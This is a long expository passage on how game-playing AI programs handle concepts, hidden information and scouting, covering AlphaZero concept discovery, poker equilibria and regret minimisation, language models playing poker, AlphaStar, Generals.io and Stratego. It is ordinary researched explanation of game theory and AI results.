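Probing can find only the concepts that researchers already know how to write down. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the later study, describes a method for finding others. The method starts from AlphaZero's plans instead of a list of human terms.

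The researchers first looked for positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. Whatever caused the disagreement was learned late in training, so it was less likely to be basic.

In each position they ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line of play it chose with lines it considered worse. They then looked for a list of weights **v**, with as many zeros as possible, that would score the chosen line higher at every step:

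**v** · **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> > **v** · **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step *t*

Here **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> contains the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> contains those after *t* moves of a worse one. For example, if the chosen line makes White's pieces more active and the worse lines don't, weights that measure piece activity would meet this condition. For a plan meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

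This produced many candidates, some of which described only a single position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker player could learn each concept from examples. The weaker player was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained it on some of the examples, then tested whether it found the final version's moves in examples it had not seen. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

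A second filter removed concepts that human games could explain equally well. Schut and colleagues fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and worked out the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from these directions and calculated

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

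They kept a concept only if this was positive however many directions they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

"Novel" here means poorly represented in a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them. A grandmaster might know an idea that rarely appears in games because opponents avoid the positions that call for it. The filter helps discard familiar ideas, but it doesn't prove that no human has had the remaining ones.

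It is also uncertain how distinct these concepts are. AlphaZero prefers the chosen line because it expects a better result from it, so weights that measured only whether White is winning could satisfy the inequality. The student test makes this less likely, because students learned a concept faster from its own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. However, training on the examples also helped them more on the random positions than training on random positions did, so part of the benefit may have come from the examples being good chess lessons in general.

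### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

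| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters' scores rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, partly because it has so few participants. Some puzzles may have been easier than others, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that trained on random positions, so it is hard to know how much they learned about the particular concepts.

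One of the puzzles shows how AlphaZero's priorities can differ from a grandmaster's. The grandmaster brings a bishop out to a central square, following the usual advice to develop the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into advancing an edge pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, and White stands better because of that weakness. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be lost after the sacrifice.

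Provoking a weakness and attacking the king are both familiar human subgoals. The grandmaster presumably knew both but missed a way to combine them that requires White to give up the queen without winning it back soon. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's plan is to advance and sacrifice a pawn near its own king to gain space. One grandmaster called the idea "not natural". Schut and colleagues explain that it conflicts with the human habit of putting material and king safety first.

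On this account, AlphaZero differs mainly in when it gives up one advantage for another. The evidence better fits the view that AlphaZero corrected human values than the view that it plays without anything like them. But it doesn't show that the program has subgoals, because the method partly assumes them. Schut and colleagues assume that a plan has intermediate aims, such as capturing a well-placed piece or controlling more of the board, and that plans in similar positions share them. Weights that rise along AlphaZero's chosen line could reflect such an aim, or they could rise as a side effect of good moves that the search chose one at a time.

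### What does a missing concept cost?

Some human concepts may be missing from programs that play well. In *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained AlphaZero on 4-in-a-row, a simple game that psychologists use to study human planning. The program played strongly but failed 93% of a set of puzzles, and its network lacked some features that seem important in human play. Adding a model of how humans evaluate positions improved accuracy on the puzzles by 15%.

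This could mean that the program was missing something a strong player needs. But in an earlier version of the study, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) reported a failure rate of 45% instead of 93%, again for a program that played strongly. A figure that differs this much between versions probably depends heavily on the choice of puzzles, the program's training or the definition of failure. The size of the improvement is also ambiguous. A program that solves 7% of puzzles would solve about 22% after a gain of 15 percentage points, but only about 8% after a relative gain of 15%.

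Puzzles can also test for something that the program's training doesn't reward. For example, a puzzle may ask for the fastest win when a player can win in either three moves or six. AlphaZero's training gives both wins a value of +1, so the program may choose the slower one and fail the puzzle without reducing its chance of winning. Puzzles may also use positions that rarely come up in games between strong players. Because better puzzle scores alone don't show whether the missing features matter for strong play, researchers would have to measure how many more games the program wins with them.

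Superhuman Go programs have lost games because of a gap in their understanding. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, used an algorithm to search for weaknesses in these programs. It found a strategy that beat them consistently and was simple enough for humans to understand. The programs can treat a group of stones that forms a circle as safe when it is in danger of capture, a danger that human players can usually see.

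Strong human players have also beaten the best programs in this way, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, even though the programs are far better at nearly everything else. Humans have the advantage of a general rule that applies to groups of any shape. A person who has learned to count the empty points around a small group can also count them around a circular one, although it takes longer.

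Self-play probably explains the gap. A program learns that a position is dangerous by losing games from it. If it misjudges circular groups, the copy it plays against does too, so neither is likely to create or attack one. The mistake therefore rarely loses games in training, however many the program plays, and more training of the same kind may not fix it.

Researchers have tried to fix the weakness but have not fully succeeded. In July 2024 Scientific American quoted Gleave as saying that such vulnerabilities "will be difficult to eliminate", and he described the problem in Go as still unsolved.

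Whether strong play requires a correct understanding of circular groups therefore depends on the opponents. A program without it can beat every human who plays normally, yet lose repeatedly to an opponent who looks for the weakness. A perfect Go player would have no such weakness, because its moves would hold up against every reply. Games between copies of a program are an unreliable way to find out which human concepts a player can do without, since the copies share blind spots.

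## How does an equilibrium poker player use information?

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so unlike Go and chess players, they have hidden information to discover. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up over four rounds of betting. On their turn, players can check (pass without betting), bet, call (match a bet), raise (increase a bet), or fold (give up the pot).

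Several human subgoals in poker concern information. Players bet a middling hand "to find out where they stand", expecting an opponent with a better hand to call or raise and one with a worse hand to fold. They read opponents by inferring their cards from how they bet and their habits from earlier hands. They also build an image, for example by showing a bluff early so that opponents will call later bets made with strong hands.

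Coaches tend to reject betting for information. PokerTrainer's *The three reasons to bet* gives only three: getting worse hands to call, getting better hands to fold, and denying opponents the chance to improve. Professionals quoted in Card Player, a poker magazine, said that information should never be the only reason for a bet, though a bet can reveal a lot about a mediocre player. A game with only three cards shows why they might be right.

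### A bet that reveals everything and loses money

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) solved a two-player game that uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one unit into the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays unseen. The first player checks or bets one unit. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player checks or bets one unit. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two units from a called bet and one unit otherwise.

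The first player has an equilibrium strategy for each number *a* between 0 and 1/3, while the second player has only one equilibrium strategy.

| Card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability *a*; after checking, folds to a bet | Folds to a bet; after a check, bets 1/3 of the time |
| Queen | Checks, then calls a bet with probability *a* + 1/3 | Calls a bet 1/3 of the time; after a check, checks |
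| King | Bets with probability 3*a*; after checking, calls a bet | Calls a bet; after a check, bets |

With these strategies the first player loses 1/18 of a unit per hand on average, which Kuhn attributes to having to act first.

Suppose the first player holds the queen and bets to find out whether the second player has the jack or the king. The bet reveals the card, because the second player always folds the jack and always calls with the king. It wins one unit against the jack and loses two against the king, for an average of −1/2. If the first player instead checks and then calls any bet, they still lose two units to the king but win an average of 4/3 against the jack, because the second player bluffs with it a third of the time. That averages −1/3. Betting for information therefore costs a sixth of a unit on average, because the second player folds a jack they might have bluffed with.

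The information also comes too late to use, because the hand ends with the second player's reply. In hold'em, a reply in one round can improve decisions in later rounds, which can make a bet more valuable. But as with scouting, a player who maximises expected winnings already counts that gain. Checking also produces information, because the opponent must then choose between betting and checking.

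### What the second player can infer

Now suppose the second player holds the queen and the first player bets. Before the bet, the first player was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. For any *a* above zero, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(jack | bet) = ½*a* / (½*a* + ½ · 3*a*) = ¼

Calling wins two units a quarter of the time and loses two the rest of the time, so it averages ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1. Folding also loses one unit, the one already in the pot. The first player bluffs just often enough to make the two choices equal on average.

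The second player still has to call at the right frequency, because the first player could take advantage of any other. If the queen calls with probability *c*, betting the jack earns the first player

½ × (−2) + ½ × (1 − 3*c*)

on average, while checking it earns −1. The two are equal when *c* is 1/3. If the queen called less often, the first player should bluff with every jack. If it called more often, the first player should never bluff.

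A program could play this equilibrium from the table above, which contains no estimate of the opponent's cards. It would play as if it had inferred that a quarter of bets are bluffs. In the terms used earlier for subgoals, the inference shows in the program's behaviour but is not represented in the program.

### Learning an equilibrium through regret

Kuhn could solve his game by hand. For larger games, programmers mostly use counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play in which the program keeps a running total of how much better each alternative action would have done. According to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), for at least the previous six years every competitive hold'em program had used a version of it.

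The algorithm treats everything a player can see as one situation, such as holding the queen and facing a bet. It starts with random play. In each round of training it compares every available action with the player's current strategy, which is possible because the program controls both sides and knows how each would respond. It adds to the action's total regret

*r*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *w*(*h*) · [*u*(*h*, *x*) − *u*(*h*)]

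Here *h* is a card the opponent might hold and *w*(*h*) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's own choices lead to this situation with that card. The payoff for taking action *x* is *u*(*h*, *x*), and the payoff for following the current strategy is *u*(*h*). In the simplest version, the player then chooses among the actions with positive total regret, with probabilities proportional to those totals.

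In one example, the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Everyone acts at random in the first round, so the first player bets half the time with a jack and half the time with a king, and each card has weight ½ × ½ = ¼. Calling is worth ¼ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 0, folding is worth −½, and the current mixture of the two is worth −¼. The regret is +¼ for calling and −¼ for folding, so the second player will now always call a bet with the queen.

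If the first player updates next, they switch to betting every king and no jacks, because their bluffs get called. For a player holding the queen, calling is now worth −1 and folding −½. The regret for folding therefore rises by ½ while the regret for calling stays the same, which brings both totals to ¼, so in the next round a player holding the queen calls half the time.

The strategies can keep swinging back and forth like this. But in two-player zero-sum games, their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. In this game, the average frequency of calling with a queen approaches 1/3.

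The algorithm never calculates the probability that the opponent holds a jack, but its weights have much the same effect. Once the first player bets jacks a third as often as kings, the jack counts for a third as much in the comparison between calling and folding. Turning the weights into probabilities would scale the values of calling and folding equally and leave the choice unchanged. Monte Carlo versions of the algorithm simulate random hands instead of working through all of them. Some of these versions have no explicit weight for the opponent's card, and bluffs count for less because they occur in fewer of the simulated hands.

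### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus, a poker program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. It beat four professionals who specialised in this game between 11 and 30 January 2017, according to *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a rival program. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus took more than 15 million core-hours of computation.

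Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, played six-player poker. It learned its basic strategy by self-play, without any human games, in only 12,400 core-hours. Each of its human opponents had won more than a million dollars at poker.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Average win per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Four professionals, each playing it alone | 120,000 | 14.7 big blinds |
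| One copy of Pluribus | Five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 4.8 big blinds |
| Five copies of Pluribus | One professional at a time, two in all | 10,000 | 3.2 big blinds |

A big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets that start each hand. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that makes poker-training software. But win rates in two-player and six-player games aren't directly comparable.

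The standard errors for Pluribus were 2.5 big blinds in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second, even with a method that removes much of the luck. Both results were statistically significant, but how much better Pluribus was remains very uncertain. Of the two professionals who played against five copies of Pluribus, Darren Elias had a statistically significant loss, while Chris Ferguson's loss was not significant.

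Pluribus's self-play supports one piece of conventional advice. Human experts consider it a mistake to "limp", or enter a hand by just matching the big blind, except for the player who has already paid half of it. Pluribus tried limping early in its training and gradually stopped. Experts also advise against the "donk bet", in which a player who ended one round by calling opens the next by betting, but Pluribus made donk bets far more often than professionals do. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* reports that poker programs also play a wider variety of hands where human experts tend to fold.

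These results show that a player can make donk bets and still beat professionals. They don't show that every donk bet by Pluribus was correct, because it could have won despite some mistakes. Its training treats similar hands as identical and considers at most 14 bet sizes at a time. With six players, its method also isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

Some human conventions may exist because equilibrium play is hard to carry out. The professional Phil Galfond explains in *Don't Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)* that solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies, change their play over tiny differences. When the fourth shared card is the five of hearts, a solver might bet a quarter of the pot 90% of the time. With the six of hearts in a similar position, it might bet three quarters of the pot 20% of the time. A human would struggle to memorise thousands of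 such rules, and even more to randomise at the right frequencies. In a Carnegie Mellon statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Elias called this kind of randomising Pluribus's major strength and said that most people can't do it consistently.

Pluribus didn't build an image either. It played a fixed strategy that didn't adapt to how opponents had played before. It kept the same alias throughout the first experiment, so the professionals could track its tendencies from day to day. Its results stayed fairly steady, which Brown and Sandholm take as evidence that the humans had found no weakness to exploit. But 10,000 hands may be too few to find a subtle one.

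### Programs that compute beliefs

A player who follows a finished strategy table uses information only implicitly. But most of the strongest poker programs also search during play, and that search requires explicit probabilities for the hidden cards.

Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why ordinary search fails when information is hidden. Suppose the first player chooses in secret, using a search that assumes the second player will choose at random. Rock, paper and scissors all have an expected result of zero, so the search might settle on always playing rock. But an opponent who knows this would always play paper. The value of playing rock depends on how often the first player would have played paper or scissors instead.

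In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents can fold whenever that player bets. Pluribus therefore tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand. It calculates a strategy for all of these hands together, and only then looks up what to do with the hand it holds.

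DeepStack and its successor ReBeL use a public belief state, which consists of everything both players can see and a probability distribution over each player's private cards, calculated from the players' strategies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates it with a three-card poker hand in which the first player has just checked. In Kuhn's game with *a* = 1/3, an onlooker who knows the strategies but sees neither card would assign these probabilities.

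| Card | First player holds it | Second player holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Queen | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| King | 0 | 0.5 |

The first player would have bet with the king, so a check means they don't have it and makes it more likely that the second player does. Each player can then refine this shared estimate using their own card.

DeepStack searches a limited number of moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the public belief states it reaches. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) explains that DeepStack's designers used expert knowledge of poker to choose training examples and simplify the network's input. The paper introduces ReBeL, a program that makes this kind of search more like AlphaZero's by combining it with self-play. Libratus needed no such network because it searched only when it could continue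 to the end of the hand.

These programs therefore do something like reading an opponent's cards, though they work from an assumed strategy rather than the opponent's personality or past play. But a program that updates its beliefs after every reply may still choose its bets for reasons other than gaining information.

To measure how much the value of a program's bet depends on information, researchers could let the program make the bet but prevent it from using the opponent's response in later decisions. If the bet's expected winnings hardly fell, information would not be the reason for the bet. Win rates and counts of donk bets don't measure this.

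Poker also gives players less opportunity to scout than StarCraft does. A StarCraft scout can look at a building even if the opponent wants it hidden. Until the cards are turned over, a poker player learns about an opponent's hand only from the opponent's actions, and a good opponent weighs the profit from each action against the information it reveals.

### When it pays to study an opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against any opponent, but it may not win much more when the opponent plays badly. In Kuhn's game, suppose the first player uses *a* = 1/3 but bets every jack instead of a third of them, so that half of that player's bets are bluffs. A second player who keeps to equilibrium still wins only 1/18 of a unit per hand, while one who notices the habit and always calls with the queen wins 5/18.

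Always calling is risky because if the first player notices and starts betting every king and no jacks, the second player loses 1/18 per hand instead of winning it. Image-building can work the same way. The first player bluffs too much until the opponent starts to call every time, and then stops bluffing. The first player would gain nothing from this against an opponent who keeps to equilibrium.

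Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistakes that fit these examples. An expected-value mistake, such as betting the queen as first player, loses money even to an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake means using sensible actions in the wrong proportions, such as bluffing with every jack. It loses no money against an equilibrium player, so only an opponent who studies it can profit.

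Phil Galfond gives an example from hold'em in which an equilibrium player bets many hands sometimes for a quarter of the pot and sometimes for three quarters. Humans who study solvers often simplify this by always betting each hand for the size that seems better for it. Even if they bluff perfectly in every other respect, they then make the larger bet with a different mix of hands than in equilibrium, so in this example an opponent holding an ace and a queen should fold to it.

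Studying an opponent takes many hands, however. Suppose the second player in Kuhn's game wants to know whether a quarter or half of the first player's bets are bluffs. If they call 16 bets with the queen and see eight jacks, they have decent evidence of too much bluffing, because an equilibrium player would show eight or more jacks only about 3% of the time. Hold'em has vastly more situations, and most hands end without anyone showing their cards. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing programs needed too many hands to match humans at exploiting opponents, except in small games.

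Calling "to see what they had" can be worthwhile even when the call loses a little money on average, because it reveals something about the opponent's strategy that may help in later hands. An equilibrium player facing another one has no such reason to call, since each already knows how the other plays.

Professional players combine equilibrium play with exploiting their opponents' mistakes. The champion Liv Boeree told Scientific American that someone who played for high stakes without studying solvers would get "eaten alive". But professionals who study solvers still have to decide when to depart from equilibrium to exploit a habit they have noticed. Galfond warns that people who aim only at equilibrium stop looking for their opponents' weaknesses.

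### Language models at the table

Large language models have learned a lot of human poker advice but, unlike Libratus, usually haven't been trained to play an equilibrium. Provost and colleagues had several of them play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a near-equilibrium program for two-player hold'em. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice what a player would lose by folding whenever possible. The best model tested by March 2026, GPT-5.3, lost 16.

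The models seemed to reason about the cards they held without considering what other cards they could have held. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, so an opponent could easily tell what a re-raise meant. In about 2% of hands, it misremembered whether its two cards were of the same suit. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so these results mainly measure expected-value mistakes. An opponent who studied GPT-5.3's habits could probably win more.

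Li and colleagues then gave language models a library of advice written by experienced human players. For each decision, a conventional program described the situation, selected the relevant advice and ruled out actions it classified as unreasonable. The models again played against GTO Wizard AI.

| Model | Loss per 100 hands without the library | Loss per 100 hands with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 big blinds | 5.7 big blinds |
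| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 big blinds | 8.0 big blinds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 big blinds | 8.7 big blinds |

The advice includes human rules of thumb such as keeping the pot small with vulnerable hands and separating strong hands from bluffs. These rules appear to help players that can't calculate an equilibrium, as one would expect if the rules are shortcuts for limited computation. But some of the improvement probably came from the accurate description of the cards and the ban on bad actions. The experts had also learned from solvers, so the ideas in the library aren't purely human.

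Earlier models could beat some opponents without playing close to equilibrium. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini won chips in a small poker game from two programs that the study classes as non-equilibrium players, but both lost to a program trained by regret minimisation. Each match had only 100 games, so luck may explain some of the differences. In the same study, some models reasoned correctly that they should fold and then raised.

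Tournaments between language models are even weaker evidence about strong play. OpenAI's o3 beat eight other models in a five-day event, but TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most of the models had trouble with bluffing and basic arithmetic.

### When equilibrium is not enough

Equilibrium play protects a player in two-player zero-sum games, but this protection does not extend to games with more players. In those games, two people can each choose an equilibrium strategy and still do badly because their strategies come from different equilibria.

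Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, however it is rotated. If three players each calculate an equilibrium separately and take their place in it, two of them may end up side by side because they chose different rotations. They could not work out which rotation the others had chosen by computing more.

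Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables without solving this problem in general. The problem may matter less in hold'em because the rules forbid players from cooperating against others, and most hands soon come down to two players.

In the board game Diplomacy, cooperation is hard to avoid. Seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. An army usually needs another's support to take a defended territory, and players often have to get that support from a rival. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained a program by self-play alone on a version without conversation. Their method produced superhuman play in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game the program's strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had learned from human games. They concluded that Diplomacy has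 several equilibria and that self-play might not be enough to master it.

The same laboratory then trained a program called Diplodocus to play well while staying close to a model of human play. The training penalized the program when its choices moved too far from the model's predictions. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. Cicero, which also negotiates in ordinary language, finished in the top tenth of players who played more than one game in an online league.

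A program trained only against itself can't learn which of several workable conventions people use, however long it trains. Diplodocus learned this from records of human games before the tournament began. Without such records, even a player that could calculate perfectly would have to learn the convention by watching the other players.

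## How do strong machines scout when a game hides information?

A perfect player scouts when it expects to gain more from better decisions than it loses by scouting. Poker is a poor test of this prediction because players can't pay to look at a hidden card. In StarCraft, Stratego and some chess variants, players can use time, pieces or moves to find out what the opponent has. Programs now beat the best humans at some of these games.

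### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, won its first ten games against professionals in December 2018, five against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The conditions were narrow, since every game used the same map and both sides played Protoss, one of the three races. TLO normally plays a different race.

In 2019 a later version of AlphaStar played all three races anonymously against members of the public. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked human players. By the same method, they estimated TLO's rating at 6,334. AlphaStar was therefore about as good as a professional, but not clearly superhuman. Its opponents also could not study it over many games to find weaknesses.

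DeepMind names scouting as one of the main difficulties of StarCraft, but neither its announcement nor the later paper measures how often AlphaStar scouted or how well it used what it saw. According to the announcement, some versions of the program began to build more workers than a base would normally have as training went on. The extra workers could have made scouting less important. Suppose 16 workers are enough to mine a base at full speed, and a surprise raid kills four. A player with 16 loses a quarter of that income, while a player with 20 loses none and so has less need of a warning. This is only a conjecture, since DeepMind describes the extra workers as an economic gain and doesn't connect them with scouting.

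Any scouting that AlphaStar did may also have come from humans. It began by copying 971,000 human games, and its later training penalised it for departing too far from human play. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human data mattered by training simplified versions on a single map. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418.

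| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Copies human play, with no further training | 936 |
| Copies human play, then trains against other programs | 1,020 |
| Also pays a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| Also gets rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program barely learned to play, though these were short training runs and a longer one might have found good strategies. But the version of AlphaStar that played the public had used human games in all of these ways, so when it sent a worker across the map early in a game, it may have been copying a human habit.

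If AlphaStar scouted badly, that would be equally weak evidence that strong players don't need to scout. Scouting may not help until many minutes later, which makes it hard to learn from wins and losses. AlphaStar also wasn't the strongest player, and it might have won more games if it had scouted better.

### Looking at one's own bases

Human StarCraft players also have to keep checking places that the fog doesn't hide. A player with the camera on a battle may not notice an attack on their own workers, so experienced players regularly look back at their bases.

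The version of AlphaStar that beat TLO and MaNa received the details of every visible unit on the map at once. DeepMind then built a version that had to move a camera, as humans do. The 2019 program received only the owner, type and position of enemy units outside the camera's view.

The camera made the program somewhat weaker. Vinyals and colleagues tested versions trained only to copy human play, and the one without a camera beat the game's "elite" computer opponent in 96% of games, compared with 87% for the one with a camera. After further training the difference was small, and DeepMind gave both versions internal ratings above 7,000. MaNa beat a camera version in an exhibition game, but that version was a prototype with only seven days of training.

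TLO, who advised the project, noticed that when he did several things at once, the camera version didn't always catch all of them. Players therefore need to check their own bases because their attention is limited, and a program that sees everything visible at once doesn't need to. With or without the camera, fog hid the inside of the enemy base unless AlphaStar had a unit nearby.

Even without a camera, AlphaStar moved its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, a rate DeepMind compares to that of the two professionals. This may be another habit learned from the human games, or the program may have done it because it had units to direct in several places.

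### Finding the enemy in Generals.io

Generals.io, a simpler real-time game, gives better evidence because a program has become superhuman at it without learning from human games. Each player starts with one square, called the general, on a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares. Players expand from there and win by capturing the enemy general. They see only the squares they own and the squares next to those.

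Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program by self-play, rewarding it only for winning or losing. It finished first in ten consecutive weekly rankings on the game's public ladder. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best of all time.

One part of scouting is strictly necessary here, because a player must see the enemy general before capturing it. The capture has to come from a neighbouring square that the player owns, and owning that square lets them see the general. The rules don't determine how much searching this takes, because a player may be able to work out where the general is before seeing it.

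Generals.io has a public scoreboard that helps with such inferences by showing each player's total number of squares and total army. If an opponent's army drops by about 45 within a few turns although nobody has fought them, they have probably captured a castle, a square that produces new units but takes 40 to 50 units to capture. They will be stronger later but are weak now, so this may be a good moment to attack. A StarCraft player would need to send a scout to learn this. The Generals.io program receives the recent history of both totals as part of its input.

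Straka and colleagues also found signs that the network estimates where the enemy general is. The network contains many "attention heads", each of which controls how much it draws on different parts of its input. The researchers divided the board into 64 blocks and recorded which block one head concentrated on most.

| Stage of the game | On the general's block | On it or a neighbouring block |
|---|---|---|
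| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| After seeing the general | 94% | 99% |

Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. In one game, the head's attention narrowed further while the program saw nothing new. This may be because an enemy who had started nearby would already have attacked.

Most of the network's 56 heads had no clear meaning, and the researchers chose this one because its pattern matched something they understood. They didn't alter it to see whether the program's moves changed, so the program may not rely on it. They also don't report how many moves the program uses to explore. It may scout less often than a human because it infers more, but this is untested.

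### Scouting and hiding in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, both players learn what both pieces are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A player can therefore identify an enemy piece by attacking it, but this reveals the attacker and may lose it. Each side has eight Scouts, which are weak but can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line.

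*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a program that learned by self-play. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a Stratego website, and took third place in the site's rankings. That result overstates its strength, because most of the best players had left Gravon by 2022, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

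DeepNash's games still show how a program can weigh information against pieces. At one point in a game it went on to win, DeepNash was behind in material, having lost a 7 and an 8, both strong pieces. But it knew where the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s were, while the opponent had identified none of DeepNash's remaining pieces. DeepNash's network estimated the result at 0.403 on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, which is about a 70% chance of winning if we ignore draws.

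In another position, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9, but its network gave that move zero probability. Perolat and colleagues think that keeping the 9 secret was worth more than the 6. DeepNash also used a Scout to mislead an opponent. It chased an enemy 8 with the Scout, as if the Scout were the 10, the strongest piece. The opponent then attacked the Scout with the Spy, which can defeat the 10, and lost the Spy. These examples are hand-picked, so they show what DeepNash could do but not how often it did it, and the explanations come from people who watched the games.

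Sokota and colleagues trained a much stronger program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000. It won 15, drew four and lost one of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses a "belief network", trained on the program's games against itself, to generate likely arrangements of the hidden pieces. A search then plays out possible moves in each arrangement. To measure how much the network's estimates help, the researchers replaced them with estimates that would be correct if the opponent moved at random.

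| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search, assuming that the opponent moves at random | 2,148 |
| Search with the belief network | 2,218 |

The belief network adds 70 points, enough to score about 60% against the version without it, though the margins of error overlap slightly. The full value of inferring the opponent's hidden pieces is probably larger, because even the weaker versions can make inferences from the opponent's earlier moves, which the network that suggests moves takes into account.

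Ataraxos can make these inferences without losing pieces, so they can replace some attacks on unknown pieces. Like the equilibrium poker programs, it interprets moves by assuming its opponent plays a particular strategy, in this case Ataraxos's own, so it doesn't need to study the individual opponent.

Players who watched Ataraxos said that its pieces were hard to identify from their movements and that it kept its Scouts for longer than humans do. Keeping them would make sense if information becomes more useful late in the game. Suppose only two enemy pieces remain, the Flag and a Bomb, and a player doesn't know which is which. Most pieces that attack a Bomb are lost, so a player with one such attacker left has an even chance of hitting the Flag. A player who also has a Scout can use it to attack one of the two pieces first. If that piece is the Flag, the player wins, and if it is the Bomb,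 the other attacker can take the Flag. At the start of the game, identifying one of 40 pieces may not change the player's plan.

Scouts also become more mobile as the board empties, which would be a reason to keep them even if they revealed nothing. Sokota and colleagues report the players' impressions, but they don't count Scout attacks or separate the value of mobility from the value of information.

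### Moves that also reveal the board

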